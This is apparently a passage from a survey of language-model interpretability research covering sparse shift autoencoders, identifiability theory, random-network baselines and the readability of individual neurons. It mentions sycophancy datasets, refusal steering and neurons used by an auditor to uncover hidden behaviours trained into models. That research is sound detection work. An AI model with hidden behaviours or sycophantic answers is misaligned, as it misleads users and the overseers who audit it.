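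1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all. In the paper's example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" have the same shape and object, but differ in colour, texture and the opening adjective. Nobody needs to label these differences.
2. Run both texts through the language model and subtract the activations of the first from those of the second, using the last token at the final layer. Call the result δz.
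3. Translate δz into a list of concept changes with a linear encoder, and back into activations with a linear decoder.
4. Train both to reproduce δz accurately while keeping the average number of nonzero concept changes below a limit β. Because a count is hard to optimise, the researchers limit the total size of the changes instead.
5. Use each column of the decoder as a steering vector for one concept.

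The method assumes that the model represents concepts linearly, so that z = A·c for activations z, concepts c and some matrix A. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. It implies

δz = A·δc

where δc lists the changes in the concepts. Concepts that stay the same have a change of zero and drop out, so the autoencoder has to deal only with those that vary between the paired texts.

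Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that the learned changes match the true ones, up to order and scale. The theorem requires the varying concepts to affect the activations in linearly independent ways, so there can't be more of them than there are activations. The encoder must have exactly one output per varying concept, and β must equal the true average number of changes. The pairs must also be varied enough to separate the concepts.

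### When sentiment and topic always change together

Suppose that s is the change in sentiment between two texts and t the change in topic, measured on a scale from politics to sport. Without the limit on changes, an autoencoder could just as well learn the mixtures s + t and s − t. If equal numbers of pairs differ in sentiment alone, in topic alone and in both, the two solutions need different numbers of nonzero changes:

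| The texts differ in | Changes with separate variables | Changes with mixed variables |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1 | 2 |
| Topic | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 2 |

With β at 1.33, the mixed solution exceeds the limit. But if every pair differs in both sentiment and topic, only the third row of the table applies. Both solutions then need two changes, so the limit can't distinguish them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use this case to show how the guarantee can fail.

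In a more extreme case, where every favourable text is about sport and every unfavourable one is about politics, a single variable could reproduce all the differences. An engineer who uses it to make a political text more favourable may end up with a text about sport. Adding some unfavourable texts about sport would help, but adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't.

For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together include changes to all the other concepts. With two concepts, this means each must sometimes change alone. With three, every pair can change two concepts, as long as all three combinations of two occur. The concepts can be correlated.

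### Tests on language models

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested their method mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from 2024. Four of their data sets contain simple word pairs, such as an English word and its French translation. The other four come from existing text collections about truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and people's gender and occupation. The table shows the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between learned variables and concept labels. GemmaScope is a published collection of SAEs trained on large amounts of text. The probe is the only method that received labels.

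| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender only | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

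The new method scored highest on all the simple data sets, and its lead was largest on the one with correlated concepts. Each pair in that data set changes only one concept, so it suits the theorem well but doesn't test the failure case in which two concepts always change together.

On real text, the shift autoencoder's lead over GemmaScope was small. It was 0.01 for refusal and 0.08 for the biographies, both less than the variation between runs (0.04 and 0.21). The probe scored highest on all four real data sets. Its perfect score for sycophancy shows that the activations contained the concept, which the shift autoencoder failed to isolate.

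The experiments also depart from the theorem. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, so the encoder has as many outputs as the model has activations. The extra outputs can raise MCC by chance.

Steering accuracy measured how closely a steering vector's direction matched the real difference between two texts that differed in a single concept. Methods with a higher MCC generally steered more accurately. But when Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues gave the encoder more outputs than there were varying concepts, steering improved while MCC fell substantially. Steering accuracy therefore depends on more than how well a method identifies the concepts.

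In another test, they learned a vector from English and French words for occupations and applied it to words for household objects. It transferred well, while vectors from SAEs did no better than simple baselines. They also had the model continue sentences about people in male-dominated jobs, such as the head of a technology start-up. Their gender vector produced mostly female pronouns at a lower strength than GemmaScope's did. They used gender labels to find this vector among the decoder's columns. A user without labels could try each column and read the resulting text, but would still have to name the concept.

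The tests used ready-made pairs of contrasting texts. The researchers suggest that users could pair texts at random, but two random passages may differ in so many concepts that the guarantee no longer applies. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary and do not claim that the method is generally better than SAEs. The method also recovers no causal arrows between concepts, so users can't use it to predict whether changing one concept should change another.

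### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes many failures of existing tools to non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested so many spots in the salmon's brain that some, by chance, seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

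The paper reports a similar experiment with a version of BERT, an early language model, that had random weights and no training. When this network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activity correlated with sentiment (p < 0.05), and a probe could predict sentiment to some extent. The paper acknowledges that the correlations would probably disappear after correcting for the number of tests. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network's activity still carries scrambled information about the words in a review. A classifier can probably use it to detect words like "awful".

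Other studies cited in the paper found apparently interpretable SAE features in random language models. An exhaustive search of small networks found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, and many remained after the researchers kept only those that were accurate and as small as possible.

The paper distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Probes and SAEs suffer mainly from underspecification, because many models can fit the same activations. Researchers can address this by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance only simple ones. Ablations suffer mainly from overdetermination, as when either of two parts is enough to cause a refusal. This calls for more varied interventions, such as switching off both parts together.

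To make this precise, the paper treats an explanation e as a simple model that answers questions about the network, and defines its average error as

L(e) = E_q[ D(true answer to q, answer from e) ]

where q is a question, such as what the network would output with one part switched off, and D measures the difference between two answers. The explanation is identifiable if only one e has the lowest error, apart from harmless differences. If several do, researchers should report all of them.

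A less demanding safeguard is to repeat the analysis on networks with random weights. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects look much smaller. Comparison with a shuffled graph would have been a similar check on the pathways in the SENA model. Passing the test suggests that training produced the pattern, but other explanations may fit equally well.

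### Whether useful tools need a unique answer

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues discuss a pragmatic alternative that Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025. Researchers would choose measurable tasks on which success should bring them closer to their real goal, and judge tools by their results on those tasks. Successes include concepts extracted from a chess program, which helped grandmasters improve, and steering vectors, which can make language models refuse requests. Such a vector is useful even if ten others would have the same effect.

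Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on one task may not transfer to another. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when a user rephrases the question, and SAE-based probes that fail on new kinds of text. They think identifiability makes such failures predictable because it specifies which assumption to check. For sentiment and topic, a researcher would check whether each ever changes without the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic aims but warns that a benchmark without a random baseline can still reward false discoveries.

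The reply is convincing as advice on what to test, but less convincing as an argument that practical tools need a guarantee. Yi and colleagues showed in their work on extrapolation that identifying a variable does not ensure that a model will behave predictably under new conditions. An engineer who wants a refusal vector to work on new kinds of prompt has to test it on those prompts, whether or not it comes with a guarantee. Uniqueness matters more for claims that something is absent. If a developer removes one route to dangerous behaviour and concludes that the model is now safe, a second route would make that conclusion false. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict failures in advance.

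### The case for reading ordinary neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons, the units in a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), seemed impossible to interpret. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

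In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this picture is mostly wrong. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

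Many responses that seem unrelated are connected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained an old image model with modern improvements to its design, while keeping its size and data the same. Nearly all the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

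Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90 percent figure depends on how one treats weak responses and what counts as a single function. Someone who accepts "do it yourself" as an extension of "iy" will count fewer polysemantic neurons.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied. From the description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the test compared activating passages with random text, so even a vague description might do well.

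A stricter test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron helps to produce the word "John", which is the name of the Gospel and the first word of the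 tool's name, John the Ripper.

Shone and Dunlap read such contributions with the J-lens, which builds on a technique introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that the J-lens measures how a small change at one layer typically affects the final layer, and converts this effect into the words that become more likely.

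Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out a neuron contributing one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. A neuron's contribution kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

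Other studies give mixed evidence on whether neurons are good units for interpretation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, by contrast, reports that even neurons strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others, although often at different strengths. For AlexNet, an image model from 2012, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components were more complete and easier to interpret than neurons. Cammarata's results with a retrained image model suggest that findings from such old designs may not apply to newer ones.

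The most direct challenge concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Even if each neuron has a clear description, nobody could follow 286,000 of them at once. The study also found that, when an expert that is always on is included, the model tested by Tigges and colleagues keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule, instead of 7.8 percent. It did not test the claim that 90 percent of neurons have one main job.

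If the neuron findings hold up, they remove the ambiguity of choosing axes, because the neurons are already part of the network, whereas an autoencoder's features depend on how researchers train it. Several circuits of readable neurons could still explain the same behaviour. The findings also don't make sparse shift autoencoders unnecessary, because these work on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream even if they don't in the neurons.

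Neurons can be useful without a uniqueness theorem, which supports the pragmatic position. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
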